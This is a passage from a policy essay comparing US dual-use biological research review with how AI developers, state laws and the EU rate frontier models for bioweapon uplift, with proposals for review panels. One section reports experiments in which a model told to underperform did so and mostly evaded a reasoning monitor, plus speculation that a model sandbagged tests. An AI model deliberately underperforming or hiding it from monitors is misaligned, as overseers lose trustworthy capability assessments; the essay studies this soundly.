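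OpenAI also seems to apply precaution differently at the High and Critical levels. It rated models High without proof that they gave uplift, but it did not rate Astra Critical on the chance that the tests had missed something, although it acknowledges that evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do. This is probably because High safeguards were already in place for earlier models, while a Critical rating would bring obligations during development. Similarly, reviewers had more reason to argue about what counted as dangerous biological research when the consequences of that label grew from extra oversight to a funding ban.

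Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors," yet Anthropic judged that the model did not cross CB-2. These findings are compatible in at least two ways. The model might help a capable team a great deal with known weapons but very little with novel ones, or it might help with novel weapons, but not enough. On the first reading, the next model crosses CB-2 if it becomes more inventive, while on the second it could cross by giving better help of the same kind. In September, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, which fits both readings.

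OpenAI's next release produced more varied evidence, reported in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026). *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the card's description of a test by Sequitur Research, in which the model had to plan and run weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms without further guidance. The test is much closer to real work than a multiple-choice question. However, OpenAI had not yet set a threshold for "concerning uplift" on it, so even an excellent score could not have automatically triggered a higher rating.

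Assessors reached different conclusions about the model's biological capabilities. The blogger thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that scores on OpenAI's High-level biological tests fell slightly, while Sequitur found large improvements. SecureBio found mixed changes and no distinct step up in biological capability. Two experts in pandemic science tried to get the model to produce ideas for new biological threats, and Turner quotes their verdict that it "shows weakness" at this. These assessments measured different abilities, so they aren't strictly inconsistent, but someone at OpenAI had to decide which results mattered most, and the definition of the thresholds doesn't include a method for this.

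thezvi suspects another explanation, which is that the model recognized the tests and did less well than it could have. This is speculative, since changes in training or refusals could also lower a score. But OpenAI's own experiments with the first Astra show that the possibility is hard to exclude. When OpenAI instructed that model to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught less than 11 percent of the answers it had got wrong on purpose. The company concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert underperformance reliably.

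The model was explicitly instructed to do this, so the results aren't evidence that it does so on its own. Still, they point to a problem that a biological review committee faces only with people. A virus won't behave differently because it is under review, although an investigator might understate what an experiment could produce.

OpenAI has begun preparing for a model that crosses the Critical biological threshold and is developing four scenarios to guide its analysis of threats and safeguards. If it publishes enough about these scenarios, outsiders may be able to see what would change its assessment. Until then, they can predict little except that the next model will be rated at least High.

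### What the randomized trial can tell deciders

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some novices a model, withhold it from others and compare their results. Hong and colleagues published a trial of this kind in February 2026, with 153 participants and AI models from mid-2025. On the main outcome, 5.2 percent of the participants with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it.

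This is weak evidence against OpenAI's decision in July 2025 to treat ChatGPT agent as High. Models of the same generation gave novices no visible advantage, but the percentages correspond to only 4 successes among 77 participants in the AI group and 5 among 76 in the other. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of AI on the success rate runs from a decrease of about 9 percentage points to an increase of 6. At the upper end, the models would have nearly doubled the success rate, from 6.6 to almost 13 percent. A trial of this size had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the models raised the success rate to at least about 22 percent, more than three times the rate without them.

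The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence about a moderate one. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much help is "meaningful," which OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify. If only a tripling would matter, it is reasonable to conclude that mid-2025 models fell short of High, but the trial doesn't settle the question if a doubling would matter too. Someone worried about a doubling might add that even a small increase in the number of people able to make a mass-casualty weapon is serious.

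In OpenAI's defense, it claimed in 2025 only that it could not rule out uplift, and the trial doesn't rule it out either. The precautionary rating was therefore defensible both before and after the result. That is a strength of precaution, but it also makes the rating hard to refute. A trial that found no effect would have to be far larger than this one to persuade a cautious company to lower its rating.

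The trial also tested models that were more than six months old when the paper appeared and over a year old when OpenAI rated Astra. As of early October 2026, no comparable trial with 2026 models appeared to have been published. Recruiting novices, running the laboratory work and analyzing the results takes months, and a developer may release several models in that time. A DURC committee had a milder version of this problem, because new findings could overturn its verdict on the plague project, but the project itself would be the same months later.

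Decision-makers therefore rely on tests of what a model knows, which are quick and can include the newest model, and use slower studies of people as a check. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies could change its conclusion about Astra. The two kinds of evidence can conflict. Astra scored more than twice as well as the average virologist on troubleshooting questions, but the only randomized trial found no benefit from older models on its main outcome. This may be because models have improved, because the trial was small, or because people who can't do laboratory work need more than correct answers. Only a trial with current models would distinguish between these explanations.

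### What the statutes count as assistance

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets a different test. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will play a material part in a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The law lists ways a model could contribute, including by providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

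The law's numbers give reviewers a way to measure the size of the harm, which the DURC definition never had. A reviewer deciding whether a disease outbreak is "broad" enough can at least start from 50 people. But the law is less specific than OpenAI about who receives the help. "Expert-level" describes the quality of the assistance, so a model could meet this part of the definition by advising either a novice or a professional.

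SB 53 also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). This exclusion puts into law the baseline that the DURC definition lacked. Like OpenAI's 2021 baseline, it prevents a developer from excusing one model because another model would have given the same answer.

How much the exclusion removes is debatable, but it is better read narrowly. On a broad reading, a developer could argue that nothing in a model's output about biology is new, because almost every fact in it came from some published text. A textbook may contain the general principle, but it doesn't explain what a beginner should change after a particular failed experiment. If tacit knowledge and troubleshooting are the main obstacles, as OpenAI believes, the most worrying assistance often isn't available "in a substantially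 similar form" anywhere else.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely. Both laws require large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks, but let them set the thresholds themselves. Neither law assigns officials to determine uplift case by case.

A company may therefore use two definitions at once. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices match California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. A model that helps many novices make a weapon likely to injure 30 people could be rated High under the Preparedness Framework, if OpenAI considers that a severe threat, without posing a catastrophic risk under California's law.

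### How biological research policy treats computational work

Federal biosecurity policy has been moving away from routine review of computer models. In 2014, officials considered adding computational biology to the institutional review rules but decided against it. The 2024 policy came closer, encouraging universities to oversee computational research, whoever paid for it, if the work could produce models "directly enabling" the design of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential or a novel biological agent or toxin. The U.S. Government suggested that institutions assess the benefits and risks, decide whether the research should go ahead, and plan how to share the results and datasets responsibly.

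This would have subjected an AI model to something like a DURC review. But the section was voluntary guidance, so a university could ignore it. It also described a tool using the word "directly", which officials had just removed from the definition of DURC. A specialized program that outputs designs for a toxin would presumably meet the description. A general chatbot that helps a biologist use such a program might not, even if the chatbot gave more help to the person who needed it most.

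The 2026 funding ban applies to computational work only when it involves a foreign entity of concern or leads to a proposal to make a dangerous agent. But the U.S. Government defines life sciences research to include bioinformatics, and it requires institutions to evaluate all such research for danger. A computational biologist may therefore still have to attest that a project isn't dangerous gain-of-function research. This should be easy to determine, because that category covers only research with a biological agent.

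There is a good argument for waiting to review research until it reaches the laboratory. A design harms nobody until someone makes it, most computational biology is harmless, and universities would struggle to review every model their researchers train. A government that controls the physical step also doesn't have to predict what software will be able to do in a year.

The argument is much weaker for people who never apply for a grant. The policy covers a scientist at a federally funded university who wants to build an AI-designed virus, but a wrongdoer who gets the same design from the same software and works in private has no proposal to review. For that person, the remaining controls are the developer's safeguards and the difficulty of obtaining materials.

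Nextgov reports that in June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and other executives and scientists signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening and recordkeeping for online orders of synthetic DNA. They warned of a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would meaningfully erode. Screening would apply whichever AI model a customer had consulted, and would work even if the developer had rated that model wrongly.

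The 2026 policy's only provision for computational work is the interagency group that will monitor developments in biology and AI. The policy sets no deadline for the group, does not require it to publish, and gives it no power to refer a model for review, although it sets a 90-day deadline for creating the body that reviews biological proposals. Officials must revisit the whole policy at least every four years and consider new technology when they do. The models in one randomized trial were out of date before the paper appeared, so the group's advice will matter only if someone acts on it in much less than four years.

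## Which lessons carry over to AI, and which review designs they favour

AI developers now rate their own models against thresholds they wrote themselves. Several researchers have proposed borrowing from biology's longer experience, though they disagree about how much.

### The case for copying DURC review

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) makes the broadest proposal, which is to classify research on generative AI, including the large language models behind chatbots, as DURC. It argues that nothing in the definition of DURC restricts it to biology, and it rewrites the seven effects listed in that definition for software. For example, it replaces changing which hosts a pathogen infects with lowering the cost of an attack so that more people can attempt it, and it replaces disrupting immunity with outpacing fact-checkers and other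 defenses against false content.

This translation is so broad that almost any capable language model would qualify, but the DURC label is useful only if it picks out a small part of a field. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also leave the review committee out of their recommendations. They ask for standard tests for deliberate abuse, independent adversarial testing, published results, better training data and watermarks on machine-written text. Much of the benefit they expect is political, because treating AI as DURC would show that governments recognize how much it could change society.

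In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) borrow less from dual-use research review. They use the experimental outcomes in the 2024 federal policy to derive matching capabilities for AI models that work with biological data, such as genetic sequences. Evaluators would test for these capabilities, starting with those that could contribute to a pandemic, and developers would decide in advance which results require which precautions. They would replace committee judgment with measurement wherever possible, warning that evaluations otherwise risk being "overly subjective and inconsistent."

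*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) proposes the closest thing to a real DURC review. Reviewers would assess a biological AI model before training if its developers could reasonably expect it to have a dangerous capability, or if they planned to train it on sensitive pathogen data. The reviewers would score the risks and benefits, combine the scores, and recommend precautions such as leaving out some data or restricting access. As a last resort, they could advise against building the model.

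The best argument from supporters of early review is that later precautions often come too late. In a survey of more than 1,100 biological AI models, fewer than 1.5 percent had any safeguards against misuse. Many developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, and nobody can recall the copies.

Four of the five people behind this proposal also worked on the 2025 paper, so the two papers aren't independent support. They also limit the idea to biological models. In a general-purpose model, dangerous capabilities emerge without anyone intending them, so an early review has less information to work with. Hanke and colleagues call the existing laboratory frameworks inappropriate for biological AI models and want a new framework.

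### The case against

Much of the case for caution comes from GAO's criticisms of the HHS review and Greene and colleagues' evidence that reviewers disagree. A developer who copied the federal process would be adopting one whose results almost nobody outside the government can check.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis raise several objections to their own proposal. Guidance on dangerous research asked scientists to consider "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios across fourteen categories of damage, a task better suited to lawyers than to working biologists. Risk-benefit analysis can be manipulated, and it may be even harder for a general-purpose model because nobody built it to provide one particular benefit.

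Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite an older argument about whether scientists should judge their own field. David Resnik thinks self-regulation can work if scientists take part in good faith, while Michael Selgelid warns that this may overestimate scientists' ability to assess security risks. AI companies have the added problem that they need to promote the products they are judging.

None of these critics argues against reviewing dangerous work. GAO asked for a written standard and more openness, and Greene and colleagues want better deliberation. They object to the system as officials built it, so it matters which of its faults come from biology and which would recur in a similar system for AI.

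### Where the analogy holds

A finished model is easier to compare than a research proposal, because two evaluation teams can run the same tests on it. But by then the developer has paid for the training, and has more to lose from a bad verdict than a scientist whose experiment hasn't started. Reviewing the plan avoids this problem, though it works best for models with a narrow purpose. For example, reviewers can see the risk in a plan to build a model that predicts how viruses escape immunity.

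Measuring a model instead of forecasting an experiment helps reviewers less than it seems to. There is a gap between test scores and what beginners can do, and a biological model's capabilities can themselves be hard to measure. Pannu and colleagues point out that someone may have to make a newly designed protein to find out whether it works. That would be unsafe if the design were dangerous, and the U.S. government has asked for tests that use harmless substitutes. Still, reviewers who start from the same scores have fewer facts to disagree about.

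Reviewers of frontier AI models would also have fewer cases than reviewers of dual-use research. NIH alone supported a few hundred projects a year involving the listed agents, while a handful of companies release a few frontier models each. Reviewers can therefore spend far more time on each model, but they will struggle to measure their own consistency. If two panels judged the same 12 models and disagreed about three, the disagreement rate would be 25 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 5 to 57 percent. Biological AI models are numerous enough to give a better estimate.

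DURC rules depended on federal money. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (Zhang, 2026) lists gaps for privately funded work as the limitation of the 2024 policy, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis feared that an AI version would lack "teeth" because the main developers don't rely on grants. That objection is weaker now that several states have passed laws that bind private developers directly. But a regulator that fines a company may have to defend its reading of the rule in court, whereas a funder can turn down a borderline project without proving much. Undefined words such as "meaningful" would therefore cause more trouble for regulators than they do for funders.

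In both fields, someone with a stake in the outcome carries out the first review. Hanke and colleagues expect academics to avoid flagging a model if they would lose time or funding to a review, and companies to put commercial interests ahead of accepting a delay. These incentives remain when the work is software, so the lessons about referral and independence carry over best. The lessons about forecasting an experiment's outcome carry over least, except to biological models that nobody has trained yet.

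### Choosing cases and forming a judgment

Reference cases are real or invented cases with an agreed answer and the reasons for it. They would help when two committees accept the same facts but read a word like "directly" differently. Hanke and colleagues call for such anchoring examples, and Greene and colleagues propose giving reviewers the considerations that proved important in earlier assessments. Experts would have to spend time agreeing on the answers and replace the cases as models improved. The best objection is that a wrong answer would spread to every panel, so they would agree more often but make the same mistake. Recording dissents next to each answer would at least show later reviewers where it was weak.

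Someone other than the developer should be able to send a model for review. HHS's review group had to wait for agencies to refer projects, and it received only four. Hanke and colleagues would let funders, as well as investigators, start a review. A measurable threshold can also trigger one. A 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10²³ computing operations. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025. Illinois now uses 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times as many, to define the frontier models its new law covers.

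A trigger like this doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about danger, but it makes reviewers spend time on harmless models. Developers can also object that computing power is a poor guide to risk, since a small model trained on pathogen data may be more dangerous than a large one trained on novels. Hanke and colleagues' second trigger partly answers this objection because it depends on how sensitive the training data are. They note that assessing the data takes less judgment than predicting what the model will be able to do.

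Private scoring is probably the easiest improvement to make. Greene and colleagues recommend that panel members think alone and then each share their first thoughts in full before any discussion begins, so that the first or most senior speaker doesn't set everyone else's opinion. They also want reviewers to write down what could be harmed and how, because two people who both rate a risk as 4 may have different harms in mind. This might add an hour to a meeting, but it leaves a record of how far members differed before they influenced one another. People tend to defend a position once they have written it down, so private scores might preserve disagreements that a conversation would have settled. Letting members revise their scores after the discussion should reduce that risk.

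### Checking decisions from outside

A second panel could review a random sample of models without knowing the first panel's answers, and the organization in charge could publish how often the two agreed. Nobody appears to have done this for DURC, although the new federal body will be able to audit up to a quarter of negative attestations. Hanke and colleagues propose that at least two independent reviewers consider every case. They would also keep an anonymized registry of decisions to show reviewers how others handled similar cases and to find criteria that people apply differently.

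Each duplicate review doubles the work on a case, and with so few frontier models the sample might have to include nearly all of them. A more serious objection is that publishing an agreement rate rewards panels for agreeing, even if they agree only because they clear every model. The organization should therefore also publish the share of models that each panel found to cross the threshold. It could also include some reference cases that reviewers wouldn't recognize, to test whether panels reach the agreed answers.

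If a panel published its reasons with sensitive details removed, a later panel could follow the decision or explain why it was wrong, which HHS's unexplained refusals don't allow. Someone would have to redact the reasons, and it would be hard to keep decisions anonymous because the companies that release frontier models are well known. Developers could also object that attackers would learn from detailed reasons where a model is weak. Pannu and colleagues report that some companies already withhold their biosecurity evaluations for fear of spreading dangerous information. They suggest a secure system through which developers could share these evaluations with one another and with governments. This would help reviewers, but the public would still have to rely on the redacted reasons.

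### Split panels, new evidence and appeals

NIH's guide recommended deciding by consensus, which leaves a lot to the chair if members can't agree. A panel should know before it votes what a three-to-two split will mean. One possible rule is that after a narrow split, the developer must keep its safeguards in place until someone completes a specified test. This fits Greene and colleagues' point that reviewers have less need to agree on the size of a risk if the precautions are cheap.

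The rule could cause many delays. If each of five reviewers independently had a 30 percent chance of voting that a model crosses the threshold, 44 percent of panels would split three to two one way or the other. A developer could fairly complain that it was being delayed because the reviewers were uncertain. But a bare majority is weak evidence either way, and the delay is tolerable if the test has a deadline.

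Reviewers also need a way to reopen a decision when the evidence changes, with a clearer trigger than the one in EcoHealth's grant. Hanke and colleagues suggest "if-then" commitments, in which a developer agrees beforehand to restrict access to a model if a test gives a particular result. The drawback of reopening decisions is that developers can never treat a clearance as final. Reopening also does little once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone with a copy can keep using it, so reviewers have to be more cautious when they first decide on those models.

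Both sides should be able to appeal, unlike under the 2014 policy. In an AI process, a developer could appeal a finding that its model crossed the threshold, and a dissenting panel member or outside tester could appeal a finding that it did not. Appeals would take time and money, and a rich developer might appeal everything until reviewers gave in. Keeping safeguards in place during the appeal would remove much of the incentive to do this. The panel could also limit appeals to specific grounds, such as evidence it had ignored or an unexplained departure from a reference case.

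### Whether a fixed list would do better

A fixed list of capabilities would avoid many of these procedures. If a model crosses the threshold whenever it scores above a stated mark on a stated test, two evaluators will rarely disagree about the result. Pannu and colleagues prefer testing for capabilities to listing pathogens. They accept that lists of pathogens create "bright lines" that are easy to follow, but argue that such lists adapt poorly to new technology and can give people "an unwarranted sense of security."

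However, the paper's own table of capabilities is also a list, which the paper describes as illustrative. If a developer treated it as complete, a model with a new and dangerous ability could pass every test. Horsepox was similarly missing from the list of 15 agents.

A review system can use both lists and panels. A model with a listed capability could go straight to safeguards, which would leave panels free to consider results that the list didn't anticipate. Greene and colleagues suggest writing rules for points of near-consensus so that reviewers can stop debating them. If panels kept giving the same answer to one kind of case, officials could add it to the list. Panels' agreement rates would then fall because only the hard cases would reach them, and anyone reading those rates would need to know that.

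### One invented model before three panels

Suppose a developer has to decide whether a model would meaningfully help a beginner make a known biological weapon. The model outscores most experts on written questions about laboratory problems. In a small trial using a harmless laboratory task, 9 of 30 beginners succeed with the model and 6 of 30 without it. The developer gives the same results to three five-person panels.

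Panel A votes 4–1 that the model crosses the threshold, because most members trust the written scores. Panel B votes 3–2 that it doesn't, because the difference in the trial could easily be due to chance. Panel C votes 3–2 that it does, but the chair wants a consensus and asks for more data, and the developer releases the model in the meantime.

Now suppose the panels had agreed beforehand that four votes would settle the question, and that after a 3–2 split in either direction, the developer would for the next 90 days have to treat the model as crossing the threshold while independent researchers ran a larger trial.

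The panels also receive two reference cases about models with equally high scores on written tests. In the first, a trial large enough to detect a doubling of beginners' success found no difference, so the agreed answer is that the model did not cross the threshold. In the second, the trial was too small to rule out a doubling, so the agreed answer is to treat the model as having crossed it, as a precaution.

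The new model resembles the second case. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for its effect runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 32, which includes the 20-point rise needed to double from 20 percent. Two members of panel B and one of panel C change their votes.

| Panel | First vote (crosses – doesn't) | Result without a rule | Result with the split rule alone | Vote after seeing the reference cases | Result with both |
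|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4–1 | Crosses | Crosses | 4–1 | Crosses |
| B | 2–3 | Doesn't cross | Safeguards for 90 days and a larger trial | 4–1 | Crosses |
| C | 3–2 | No decision; model released | Safeguards for 90 days and a larger trial | 4–1 | Crosses |

The split rule does not change anyone's mind, but it keeps safeguards on the model whichever of the three panels reviews it. The reference cases bring the votes together by setting a policy for trials that are too small to give a clear answer. If the experts who wrote the second case had chosen the opposite policy, all three panels might have cleared the model just as confidently. Panels would also argue again over a model that fell between the two cases, this time about which case it resembled more.

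### Where such review could attach in law

In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a law firm's briefing, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe Illinois as the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require annual independent audits. The audits begin in 2028 and apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

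Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the requirements for safety frameworks, including the duty to follow its own framework. The developer chooses the thresholds, so an auditor could confirm that the developer had followed its procedure in rating a model even if the threshold was too lax or the rating was wrong.

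The audit is fairly independent in other respects. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and where possible it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

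A developer could write private scoring, reference cases or a split-panel rule into its framework. It would then have to follow them, and the auditor would have to report any material deviation. But the law doesn't require a developer to include them, and a developer can change its framework if it publishes a justification. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, with enforcement left to the state's attorney general. Even the larger sum is at most 0.6 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. An annual audit will also often come after the model's release.

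California chose a voluntary approach. The governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, says that from 1 January the bill will establish independent organizations to assess AI systems and models, with state requirements for their expertise. These organizations could build in duplicate review from the start. But a developer that expects a bad result can decline assessment, and if developers can choose among several organizations, they may prefer the most lenient.

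Another California bill, AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enroll with the state and give people a way to report their misconduct. That could keep some bad auditors out, but it wouldn't provide a second opinion on any model.

Embedded evaluators could get involved earlier. In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedded third-party evaluators, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI also reported that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An outside evaluator with access to test results before release could refer a model to a panel or record a dissent. However, these are company promises, so the companies decide what access to give and can withdraw it. An evaluator who works beside the staff for months may also come to share their assumptions.

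The European Commission has the strongest powers. Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), it can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, to judge compliance when the developer's information isn't enough or to investigate systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models). It can demand access to the model and its source code, and can ultimately restrict the model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

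Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, so referral doesn't depend on the developer. A company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The Act doesn't require the Commission to evaluate every model or to publish how often two evaluations of the same model agree, and it has no rule for what happens when the appointed experts disagree. The Commission writes the detailed arrangements for these evaluations, so it could probably add such a rule without new legislation.
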